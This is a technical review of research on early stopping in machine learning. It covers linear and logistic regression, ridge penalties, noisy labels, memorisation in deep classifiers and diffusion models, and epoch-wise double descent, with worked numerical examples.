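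Full-batch gradient descent fits the shared coefficient and the patterns specific to individual examples at the same time, and its gradient vanishes once it reproduces all n answers. Even with noiseless data, it then still misses about 1/(1 + n^0.1) of the signal, so its excess risk falls only as n^(−0.2). In a single pass over the data, each example is new to the model. Patterns fitted to earlier examples hardly help to predict it, so the prediction error on it keeps moving the shared coefficient towards the truth, and the excess risk falls at a rate of log n/n.

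These rates describe extremely large samples, and a single pass has the lower error only at sizes far beyond any real data set. With a million examples and the theorem's step sizes, a single pass would leave roughly 75% of the initial error, compared with 4% for full-batch training without noise. The construction therefore shows that neither method is always better, but it isn't a reason to prefer a single pass in practice.

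Wu and colleagues also identify a large class of problems in which gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than a single pass of stochastic gradient descent. In these problems, the variances below any threshold sum to at most a constant times the threshold times the number of directions with variance above it. This condition holds when the i-th largest variance falls exponentially in i, or as a power of i faster than 1/i. The spectra that violate it are closely related to those that let a model fit noisy data exactly without much harm.

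Training for several passes over the data in a fixed order could combine the strengths of one-pass training and full-batch gradient descent. Stopping after the first pass gives one-pass training, and many passes with tiny steps approach full-batch gradient descent. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this can beat the better of the two.

### When ridge has the advantage

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, reach a conclusion that looks opposed to this one. They assume that the true weights are random and uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance v. The best ridge penalty is then

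λ* = σ²/(nv),

and the error of ridge with this penalty is their benchmark. They prove that gradient descent without a penalty misses the benchmark at every stopping time, except in trivial cases such as data whose directions all have the same variance.

Early stopping differs from an explicit penalty because it trains every direction for the same time. When the true coefficients are equally large, one penalty is best for every direction, but weaker directions need longer training than strong ones.

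The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues compare how fast errors shrink as data accumulate, ignoring constant factors, while Stark and Steinberger ask whether the error reaches the benchmark exactly. The shortfall is small. Ali and colleagues show that the best stopped model's error is at most 1.22 times the benchmark under the same assumption about the true weights. That assumption also spreads the signal evenly, so it excludes the concentrated signals that gave stopping its sixfold advantage in the example. Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if the true weights point along the strongest direction of the data.

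However, their method needs less computation than leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each example in turn after fitting it to the others. Estimating σ² and v from the training data, and hence λ*, takes about as much computation as solving one ridge regression, while cross-validation takes roughly that much for every penalty it tries. The estimated penalty performs as well as λ* in the limit of many examples and features.

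### A penalty and early stopping together

One can also add a ridge penalty to the training loss and stop gradient descent before it finishes. Along each direction, the coefficient then moves towards the ridge solution instead of the best fit to the training data. Stark and Steinberger derive the expected squared error exactly. With the penalty λ* and step size η, the error of one coefficient after k steps from a start at zero is

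vλ*/(s + λ*) + (vs/(s + λ*))(1 − η(s + λ*))^(2k).

The first term is the benchmark error, and the second shrinks at every step if η is at most 1 divided by the sum of λ* and the largest variance. Variance rises during training, but the squared bias falls faster, so the total falls to the benchmark. Stopping early here saves computing time but can't improve the predictions. For any penalty above λ*, the error also falls throughout training, but it ends above the benchmark.

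Independently, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* reaches the same threshold for step sizes that change during training. With a penalty below λ* and step sizes that don't shrink too fast, some finite stopping time beats training to the end. At λ* or above, none does. In the paper's notation-free form for a single direction, the best time under constant small steps is approximately

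t = ln((s + λ*)/(λ* − λ))/(s + λ).

For s = 1 and λ* = 0.3, the best stopping time is 1.5 without a penalty, 1.9 with λ = 0.15 and 3.8 with λ = 0.29. A stronger penalty leaves less shrinkage for stopping to provide, so the best time grows without limit as λ approaches λ*.

The paper tests the threshold on 40 simulated examples with 100 features, for which λ* was 0.306. The error reached a minimum and then rose with penalties of 0 and 0.061, but fell throughout with penalties of 0.306 and 0.49. The lowest errors under the two weaker penalties were close to the final error with the best penalty.

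The paper adds that a weak penalty combined with early stopping might do better than full training with λ*. Both papers assume that the true weights have equal variance, and Stark and Steinberger's theorem shows that, under this assumption, no combination of penalty, step size and stopping time beats ridge with λ* on average. When the signal is concentrated in strong directions, the combination might still do better, since even stopping without a penalty can then beat ridge.

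The same pattern appeared with pixel data from 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small colour photographs, paired with artificial answers. Stopping early helped most without a penalty, less at half of λ*, and not at all at one and a half times λ*. The pattern held for all but one of the six step-size schedules. In that one, the steps shrank exponentially, which kept the total training time finite however many steps were taken, so the schedule had already ended the run early. Comparisons between stopped and fully trained models should therefore account for the step sizes as well as the number of steps.

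### Overconfidence in classification

Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much calibration worsens in logistic regression when the weights grow without limit on separable data. They define calibration error as the average squared gap between the model's predicted probability and the true one.

Suppose the true probability of the positive class is 0.8 for some input. As the weights grow, the model's predicted probability approaches 1 or 0, and its squared difference from the true probability approaches 0.04 or 0.64. If training never stops, the calibration error therefore stays above a positive constant, even with many training examples. The excess risk is unbounded because the logistic loss on a confidently wrong prediction grows in proportion to the size of the weights.

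As the number of training examples grows, the excess logistic risk of a well-stopped model shrinks towards zero, and so does its calibration error, which is at most half the excess logistic risk. The excess error rate, meaning the share of wrong classifications above the lowest possible, is at most twice the square root of the calibration error. An excess logistic risk of 0.02 therefore means a calibration error of at most 0.01 and an excess error rate of at most 20 percentage points. The bound on the excess error rate is loose, but it goes to zero along with the excess logistic risk.

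Wu and colleagues simulated a case with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. The i-th feature had variance i^(−2), and the true weights were 1 for the first 100 features and 0 for the rest. The excess logistic risk and excess error rate were both small at a suitable point on the path, then rose as the model began to fit every training label.

Their proof explains why a stopped model does well. Let u be a good set of weights, based on the true ones, and let f be the training loss. For a start at zero, the full form of the inequality that Paik and colleagues use to bound a stopped model's training loss is

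f(w) + ‖w − u‖²/2t ≤ f(u) + ‖u‖²/2t

for the weights w at every stopping time t. Suppose training ends at the first step where the loss is no higher than f(u). Just before that step, the loss was still at least f(u), so the inequality forces ‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖. The weights are then at most twice as large as u. The stopped model therefore fits the training data at least as well as u does without having had time to grow large weights, and standard theory then limits its error on new data. To apply the rule, however, one would have to compute f(u), which requires the true weights.

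### Can rescaling repair an interpolating classifier?

If overconfidence were the only problem, one could correct it by shrinking all the weights by a common factor after training. This changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted classes, which depend only on the direction of the weights. Wu and colleagues show that the direction can also be poor.

In one class of problems, the number of directions is of order n log n, where n is the number of training examples, and only a few directions contain signal. Every linear model that classifies all the training examples correctly then has an excess error rate at least of order 1/√(ln n). To bring this lower bound down to ε, n must grow like e^(c/ε²) for some constant c, so halving the bound means raising n to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Under weak conditions, a model stopped early needs only polynomially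 many examples. If the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−2) and the true weights have finite size, the stopped model's excess error rate falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so halving this upper bound takes about eight times as many examples.

The bound applies to the widest-margin classifier, whose direction gradient descent converges to, but it does not apply to every kind of data. Other researchers have found high-dimensional problems in which that classifier predicts well despite noisy labels. Wu and colleagues see their theorem as complementing those findings.

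*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies data from two overlapping clouds of points, one per class, with a fixed share of labels flipped at random. The logistic model is wrong for such data because the flips keep the true probability of each class away from 0 and 1, but stopped gradient descent still reaches the best rate that any classifier can guarantee. If the variances fall as i^(−2), its excess error rate falls as n^(−2/3). The excess error rate of an interpolating linear model falls no faster than 1/log n when the number of features is of order n log n.

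In their simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error rate fell at first and then rose as training approached interpolation. The errors of stopped models closely followed the predicted rates at different sample sizes. The stopping rule in their theorem ends training when the weights reach four times the size of the best classifier's weights, which is also unknown in practice.

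### Stopped and penalised classifiers

A ridge penalty keeps the weights finite, as early stopping does, so the failures of endless training aren't a reason to prefer stopping to a penalty. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees for stopped models carry over easily to ridge-penalised logistic regression. They also prove a bound on the distance between the stopped and penalised models for any smooth convex loss.

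Let w be the stopped weights at time t, and let u now be the weights that minimise f(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ = 1/t. The inequality for gradient descent becomes

f(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ f(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

Because u minimises the penalised objective, and the penalty makes that objective curve upwards in every direction,

f(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² ≤ f(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² − (λ/2)‖w − u‖².

Combining the two lines and cancelling f(w) leaves

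‖w − u‖² ≤ ‖w‖²/2.

The stopped weights are therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised weights, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. These bounds hold at every stopping time and for every problem of this type, provided gradient descent starts at zero and takes small enough steps. Predictions can still differ substantially within these bounds. If the inputs are spread equally in all directions, two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of them.

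For logistic regression on separable data, both paths converge to the direction of the widest-margin classifier. Whether the distance between them also shrinks depends on the data. If the examples closest to that classifier's boundary span all the directions in the training inputs, the distance shrinks to zero under a suitable matching of penalties to stopping times, even though the weights on both paths grow without limit. Wu and colleagues also give a data set of two points for which the distance grows to infinity under every matching. Their lower bound on this distance grows like the double logarithm of the size of the weights, which is about 2.6 when that size is a million, so the paths could separate very slowly.

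The available evidence suggests that early stopping and ridge predict about equally well. Paik and colleagues prove that stopped gradient descent has the same guaranteed rate as ridge for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. In their experiments on these three models, the training behaviour, errors and weights along the two paths agreed closely, with both more and fewer features than examples. One method could still be better on particular problems, even though the guarantees are equal. In their 2026 paper on linear regression, Wu and colleagues list the comparison for logistic regression as an open question, because their proof depends on exact formulas that exist only for least squares.

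### Shallow neural networks

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, extend the guarantee for classification to neural networks with one hidden layer. Their networks start from random weights, and gradient descent on the logistic loss changes only the weights between the input and the hidden layer. A method is consistent if, as the number of examples grows, its error approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. Ji and colleagues prove that stopped networks are consistent on any two-class problem with bounded inputs, however noisy the labels, and that they also become calibrated.

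Their procedure runs gradient descent for a limited number of steps and keeps the model with the lowest training loss among those within a chosen distance of the starting weights. Choosing the distance well requires knowing the true probabilities. The guarantee still holds without that knowledge, but the network must be wider. For an excess risk of order ε, the required width grows like 1/ε^8 if the right distance is known and like 1/ε^(40/3) if it isn't. At ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, these widths are a hundred million units and more than ten trillion. Networks this wide can fit the data while staying close to their starting weights, where they behave almost like linear models on fixed random features. The theorem therefore gives little information about networks of practical size, whose features change substantially during training.

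Ji and colleagues also don't prove that such networks need to stop early, because they show only that a certain kind of interpolating rule fails on noisy problems with a single input variable. Such a rule reproduces every training label, and when two neighbouring examples have the same label, it predicts that label everywhere between them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 1% of neighbouring pairs have two wrong labels, and the rule misclassifies everything between them. More examples make these gaps narrower but also more numerous, so the error doesn't go away. Some interpolating rules improve as the number of input variables grows, and the one-variable result doesn't rule out that trained networks are among them.

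## Wrong labels and memorised examples: when stopping early helps

The usual argument for stopping a neural network early is that networks first learn the structure that many training examples share, and only later fit labels that the inputs do not predict, such as wrong ones. Fitting those labels is then supposed to make predictions on new data worse. If so, the best model on the training path comes before the network has fitted every label. Most experiments support this order of learning. The claim that fitting such labels worsens predictions holds for small classifiers and for image generators, but experiments from 2026 contradict it for large, deep image classifiers.

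### Shared patterns before individual labels

Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can fit random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks fit real data in the same way. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks reached high accuracy on the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

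In another experiment, a small network was trained for a single pass over the data from 100 different random starts. It classified many real examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When the inputs were replaced with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty by no more than chance would produce. If the network memorised examples one by one, they would all be about equally hard to learn, so early training must exploit patterns that examples share.

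Contrary to the usual argument, the best validation accuracy required a larger network on digits with some noisy examples than on clean digits. Arpit and colleagues suggested that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. They saw no such trend for random labels on CIFAR-10.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 digits, some with random labels. After 200 passes the network had fitted nearly all the labels, including the random ones, and its test accuracy had dropped. When they randomised half the labels and stopped after a few iterations, the network assigned nearly every training digit to its true class.

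They also proved a theorem that explains the delay. It assumes that the inputs form tight clusters, that all members of a cluster have the same true label, and that a limited share of the recorded labels is wrong. With two classes, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only the weights that lead into it. Because the inputs in a cluster are nearly identical, a change in the weights moves the network's outputs for all of them together. The correction shared by a whole cluster therefore lies in a strong direction, and the differences between neighbours' labels lie in weak ones, much as in linear regression. After a number of steps at most proportional to the number of clusters, the network gives the true label to every point near a cluster's centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

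To fit a wrong label, the network must give different outputs to two almost identical inputs. Li and colleagues show that if the inputs are a distance ε apart and the labels differ by δ, the weights must move a distance of order δ/ε. The distance gradient flow can cover grows only with the square root of the training time, so halving the gap between the inputs roughly quadruples the minimum time needed to fit the wrong label. Their theorem guarantees that a network stopped early is accurate, but does not prove that a fully trained one is less accurate.

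### Theories in which memorising does harm

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove, in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, that prolonged training on partly wrong labels harms a two-layer network. Each input has two patches, a signal that identifies the class and random noise unique to the example. At the end of an early stage of training, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Once the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' label-flip rates, so at least 10% if a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong.

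Part of this harm comes from the set-up, in which every test input contains a noise patch copied from a training example, with some fresh noise added. Patches that the network has associated with wrong labels therefore reappear at test time. The theorem has little bearing on data whose new inputs share no noise with the training set.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, find that training too long can do harm without this reuse. In their data, the label depends on one direction of the input, plus noise. The network has m hidden units, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to its number of weights. In a training time of order 1, the network finds the relevant direction, and training and test error fall together. Test error then stays roughly constant until a time of order m. After that, the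 network fits the noise and loses the direction it had found, and its test error rises to that of a method whose features do not depend on the data. A network ten times as wide, with ten times as many examples, can train about ten times as long before it overfits. Most of the analysis uses an approximation from statistical physics, backed by two rigorous results on simpler points.

### Large networks that fit every random label

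Both theories concern two-layer networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise*, compared shallow and deep networks trained on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and memorisation error as the share of training automobiles for which the network's prediction differed from the random label.

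The experiments used convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. A sixth model kept its convolutional features fixed at random values and trained only the output weights. Each model came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 weights per training example. The other five models were trained for 1,500 passes over the data with squared error, a constant step size and no weight decay. Most curves average about 30 runs.

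For the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell, then rose as the models fitted the automobiles, which is what the usual argument predicts. The larger deep networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, and further training barely changed it.

The automobiles make this a favourable test because a network can tell cars from pets, and so could store the random labels in a region of its input space that no test image enters. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore ran a control that put the random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs. At the two larger sizes, the deep networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. The later rise in test error was smaller than for the shallow and fixed-feature models, although some architectures still showed a visible gap.

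They also tried a recipe closer to ordinary practice, with logistic loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a step size that shrinks a hundredfold over the first 400 passes and then stays constant. Test error was flat for up to 1,600 further passes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the steps were by then so small that the extra passes add only about 8% to the stopping time. The runs with a constant step size do not have this problem.

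The networks fit every random label only in the sense that they classified each training example as labelled. The squared error on the training set was still above zero and falling when the runs ended, so the networks had not interpolated in the strict sense. The experiments also measured error rates but not calibration, which can worsen even when the error rate does not.

Random labels still increase test error. In runs with between 0% and 80% random labels, test error settled at substantially different levels, partly because more random labels left fewer correct ones. For the large networks, stopping early undid almost none of this increase.

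### A kernel model with a built-in penalty

To find out whether training to the end can be best, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler model exactly. Its data follow the design introduced in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026). A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow one linear rule, and the remaining fraction ε are set by coin flips. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts a new input's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The kernel, which is the formula for similarity, stays fixed, and gradient flow adjusts only the weights.

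When inputs have very many features, two random inputs are almost perpendicular. A smooth kernel then behaves like the sum of a linear similarity, which connects different examples, and an extra similarity that each example has only with itself. Let b be the ratio of the extra part to the linear part. Along a direction with variance s, the training predictions are proportional to (s + b)c, where c is the learned coefficient. Fitting the labels' component y in this direction therefore requires

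c = y/(s + b).

A new input resembles the training examples only through the linear part, so its prediction contains sc, which is a share

s/(s + b)

of y. This is exactly the share that ridge regression fits with a penalty of b. The method reproduces every training label, but on new inputs it predicts like a penalised linear model. Before the end of training, at stopping time t, the share is smaller by the factor 1 − e^(−t(s+b)).

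The three regimes follow from comparing b with the best penalty, which for this data is

b* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The threshold b* is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels, and it plays the same role as λ* in linear regression. Stopping early helps if b is below b*, while test error falls until interpolation if b is at or above it. A value above b* penalises too much, so the final error is higher than it would be at b*. At b = b*, the interpolating model has the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time.

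For example, a common kernel gives two inputs x and x′, each scaled to length √d, the similarity exp(−η(1 − x·x′/d)), where d is the number of features and a larger η makes similarity fade faster as the inputs move apart. Its built-in penalty is b = (e^η − 1 − η)/η. With 20% random labels, b* is 1.45.

| η | Built-in penalty b | Lowest test error | Error after interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | At a finite stopping time | Higher than at the best stopping time |
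| 1.59 | 1.45 | At interpolation | Lowest for any kernel at any time |
| 2 | 2.19 | At interpolation | Higher than with η = 1.59 |

The boundary between cases where early stopping helps and cases where it doesn't is independent of the number of examples per feature and the size of the starting weights. For a kernel with b = 1.89, stopping early helps once more than 26% of the labels are random, but the gains that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot are only a few tenths of a percentage point. When b is too small, adding an explicit ridge penalty to compensate reaches the lowest possible error, while early stopping gives a slightly higher one.

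The result assumes that the rule's direction is unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. It therefore doesn't cover signals concentrated in those directions, where stopping had its largest advantage over ridge. The order of learning can also change with large random starting weights, so that the kernel method fits the random labels before it has finished learning the rule. This delay resembles grokking.

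The kernel stays fixed throughout training, whereas a deep network builds its own features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not establish that large networks end up with something like the best built-in penalty, and they leave open how depth, size and architecture might produce it. In a test on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, some versions of the kernel showed almost no late rise in test error but were not necessarily the most accurate, so a flat curve does not by itself identify the best version.

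### Image generators that copy their training data

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers train the model by adding noise of many strengths to real images and teaching a network to predict that noise. Training uses no labels, and the unpredictable element is which images are in the training set.

The training loss of a diffusion model has an exact minimiser, which predicts the clean image behind a noisy input as an average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each was to produce that input. When the noise is weak, nearly all the weight falls on the closest training image, so the generated image ends up as a copy of it. A model that reaches this minimum can therefore only reproduce its training images, and any model that creates new ones must have stopped training before the minimum or been unable to reach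 it.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale face photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 2.5 million for 8,192.

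The period in which the model makes good new images therefore lengthens in proportion to the data. The two figures imply that below about 330 images there is no such period, because copying starts before quality peaks. Larger networks reached both points sooner by the same factor, so size did not change the number of images needed for the period to exist. Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks with 1 to 16 million weights, and their main experiments used stochastic gradient descent. On synthetic data, Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, passed through the same two phases in far fewer steps. The figure of 300 is therefore specific to their set-up.

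Copying begins later for larger training sets, in proportion to their size, even when every step uses every image, so that all models have seen each image equally often at any given step. This experiment was run to rule out repetition as the cause of the delay. The original experiment used at most 512 images per step, so at 300 steps per image, a model saw every image about 150,000 times before copying began, whatever the size of the training set.

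Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, explain why the time to memorise grows in proportion to the number of training images. To copy an image, the model must learn a pull towards it that acts only close to that image. With P training images, this pull affects a fraction 1/P of the data, so gradient descent needs a time proportional to P to learn it. The general appearance of faces involves all the data, so the time to learn it does not depend on P. The proof covers kernel methods, but their experiments found the same proportionality in large networks for images and text.

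One of those networks had about half a billion weights and trained on at most 16,384 photographs from CIFAR-10. For the largest training set, image quality peaked at about the time copying began, when none of the generated images were copies. By the end of training, the share of copies was 1% for the largest set and reached 100% for the smaller ones. In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common, and started both from the same random noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Once memorisation began, the faces diverged, and each model's moved closer to its own training set.

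### Why exact fitting harms a generator

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well, as some regression models do. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) proves that diffusion models cannot overfit benignly without enormous amounts of data.

A nearly minimal training loss forces a model's outputs to be distributed almost like its training images with a slight blur. A small loss on new data forces them to be distributed like the whole population of images. One model has only one distribution of outputs, so both can be true only if the blurred training set already resembles the population. Farghly and colleagues show that this takes at least

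(8σ√d)^(−d′/2)

training images, where σ is the weakest noise used in training, d is the number of pixel values and d′ is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. If 8σ√d is 0.1 and d′ is 20, the bound is ten billion images.

The formula's constants make the bound weak in practice. Common implementations stop at a noise level σ of at least about 0.0045. For images with more than about 780 pixel values, 8σ√d then exceeds 1, and the bound falls below one image. For realistic images, the evidence therefore comes from a solvable example and experiments.

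The solvable example is a linear diffusion model, scaled so that noisy images have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the training images happen not to vary in some direction, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.01, then all the variation in that direction during training comes from the noise. The model learns to remove it with a pull of strength 1/σ² = 100. The correct strength is 1, because new images do vary in that direction. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero would leave the coefficient in such a direction at zero, which does little harm if the direction matters little for the answer. In a diffusion model, the added noise reaches every direction and determines every coefficient, and most of the coefficients are wrong when there are few images.

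Early stopping corrects this because the unseen directions are also the slowest. The pull at stopping time t is

(1 − e^(−2tσ⁴))/σ²,

which is about 1 at t = 50 and 100 at t = 50,000. Farghly and colleagues also trained networks of increasing size on CIFAR-10 images. When they trained to convergence, larger networks went from poor images to good new ones and then to copies. When they stopped at the best time, test error did not grow with network size. Training one network for all noise levels also limits overfitting, because the same weights must suit strong and weak noise at once. In the linear model, this acts like a ridge penalty.

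### What decides between the two outcomes

Large classifiers and diffusion models both learn shared structure first, so the order of learning does not explain why only the diffusion models need early stopping. The solvable models suggest that the difference comes from how fitting one example changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. In the kernel model, the part that fits individual labels does so only at the training examples. Its only effect elsewhere is that of a ridge penalty, and if that penalty is strong enough, stopping early gives no further benefit.

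A diffusion model builds an image from its own successive predictions, so a pull that acts only near one training image still captures any picture that drifts close to it. The pull is strongest in the last steps of generation, when the noise is weak and the picture takes its final form. Stopping training before the model learns these pulls prevents copying, as does collecting so many images that the network lacks the capacity to store them all. In the second case, Bonnaire and colleagues find that copying does not appear however long training runs.

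This account is still a conjecture for deep classifiers. It suggests that large networks confine the effect of a random label to the neighbourhood of its example, which is close to what Arpit and colleagues proposed in 2017. However, the experiments with cats and dogs measured only the errors, not how far the effect of each memorised label spreads.

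## Test error that falls twice, or falls late

The usual rule is to stop training when the validation error stops falling, which works if the error only rises afterwards. In some runs the error rises and then falls again (epoch-wise double descent). In others it stays high long after the model has fitted its training data and then drops (grokking). In both cases, the rule can keep a much worse model than a longer run would have produced.

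### Two curves added together

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute epoch-wise double descent to parts of a model learning at different speeds. In linear regression, each direction in the inputs has its own U-shaped bias-variance curve, which tends to reach its low point later if the direction has less variance. The test error is the sum of these curves, so it can have two low points.

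For new inputs, the excess risk at stopping time t is approximately the sum over all directions of

s b² e^(−2st) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−st))².

The formula gives the prediction error at the training inputs. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that it also approximates the error at new inputs when there are many more examples than directions.

Suppose σ²/n = 0.5. A strong direction has s = 1 and b² = 1, and a weak one has s = 0.01 and b² = 100. Both contribute equally to the answers, since s b² = 1 for each, but the weak one takes a hundred times as long to fit.

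| Stopping time | Strong direction fitted | Weak direction fitted | Error from strong | Error from weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 98% | 4% | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| 110 | 100% | 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The total error first reaches a minimum, 1.31, just after t = 1. The strong direction then fits noise faster than the weak one fits signal, and the total rises to 1.41. Once the strong direction is fully fitted, its error stays at 0.5, and the total falls with the weak direction's error until about t = 110. A run stopped at the first minimum would have to continue to about t = 11, ten times as long, to reach a better model.

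The errors of the models at t = 1 and t = 10 differ by less than 0.01, but the squared gap between their predictions, averaged over training sets and new inputs, is about 0.21. At t = 1 the model has fitted 63% of the strong direction and almost none of the weak one. By t = 10 it has fitted all of the strong direction, including its noise, and a tenth of the weak one.

*A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) calls early stopping beneficial if the estimated error at the stopping point is lower than that of an endless run. In this example it isn't, because the error is 1.31 at the stopping point and 1.00 for the endless run. But this compares only those two models, and the best one lies between them on the training path.

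### How much noise it takes

Without noise, neither curve would ever rise. In the example, the total rises and falls again only if σ²/n is above about 0.21. With less noise, the weak direction's gains always outweigh the strong direction's losses. Between about 0.70 and 0.99, the first minimum has lower error than training to the end, but higher error than the second minimum. Above about 0.99, the first minimum is the lower of the two, because the noise in a fully fitted strong direction adds more error than fitting the weak direction's signal removes.

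Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found that double descent in deep networks depended on label noise and network width. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with up to 10% random labels and ten random starts per setting. With clean labels, test error fell throughout training. At the standard width, double descent appeared once about 2.5% of labels were random, and the lowest test error came at the end of training for noise levels up to 5%. At 10%, test error still fell twice, but the first minimum was lower than the second. Narrow networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

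The result at 10% is hard to reconcile with the cat and dog experiments of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, in which large deep networks performed best after fitting every random label. Size doesn't explain the difference, since ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or more than 200 per training image, and the largest networks in the other study had about 100 per image. The two studies also differ in the number of classes and in how the random labels were placed, among other things, and it is unclear which of these matters.

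Noise and size are not enough to predict the effect either. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers. Only the deepest showed double descent. It fitted the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs (passes over the data), then fitted the wrong labels while its test loss rose. From about epoch 7,000 the test loss fell again. During a million epochs of training, the smallest network's test loss rose and stayed high, and the middle network's never rose noticeably. All three fitted the wrong labels about equally well by the end.

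Kubo and colleagues compared the average activations (the outputs of the hidden units) for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The two averages grew further apart during training, mostly in the layers near the output. In the deepest network, correctly classified test images produced activations like those of correctly labelled training images. This fits the conjecture that some networks keep memorised labels from affecting their other predictions. But the separation can't fully explain the second descent, because the middle network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent.

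### A rival explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues, who brought the effect to wide attention, proposed a different cause. They defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. This number grows with training time, and they suggested that test error peaks when the number passes the size of the training set. The same idea would explain why test error can also fall, rise and fall again as networks get larger.

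Several findings count against the complexity account. Heckel and Yilmaz show that models with fewer weights than examples can also have epoch-wise double descent. In a convolutional network, they found that variance rose throughout training, whereas theories of double descent in network size rely on variance that rises and then falls. Stephenson and Lee add that the account does not explain why there is a minimum noise level.

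The proofs behind the account based on different speeds mostly concern one-layer models. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2024) extends the account to a network that multiplies two layers of weights, with no nonlinear activation. Under assumptions that let each direction evolve separately, the test error is again a sum of curves, but each direction's speed depends on the covariance between the inputs and the answers as well as on the variance of the inputs. If the two layers start out balanced, the speed depends on the covariance alone, so the curves for two directions with equal variance can still reach their low points at very different times in training.

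### Removing the second descent

If the low points coincided, one stopping time would suit every direction. Heckel and Yilmaz achieve this by giving each direction its own step size. To reach all the low points at step k, the step size for a direction must be

η = (1/s)(1 − (v/(s b² + v))^(1/k)), with v = σ²/n.

In the example, this makes the weak direction's steps a hundred times as large as the strong direction's. The errors in both directions then reach their minimums at the same time, the hump disappears, and the total error falls to 0.67, compared with 0.83 at the best single stopping time.

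The formula requires the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice. Speeding up learning in every weak direction would be risky, because early stopping relies on those directions being learned slowly when they hold mostly noise.

For neural networks, Heckel and Yilmaz change the step sizes of whole layers. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels and found that its last layer learned faster than the convolutional layers before it. Giving the last layer a smaller step size removed the double descent and reduced the lowest test error. In ResNet-18, smaller steps for the later half of the layers had a similar effect on the test error curve. Their theorem for two-layer networks is much weaker evidence, because it requires a width that grows with the tenth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about 10^30 units, ignoring constants.

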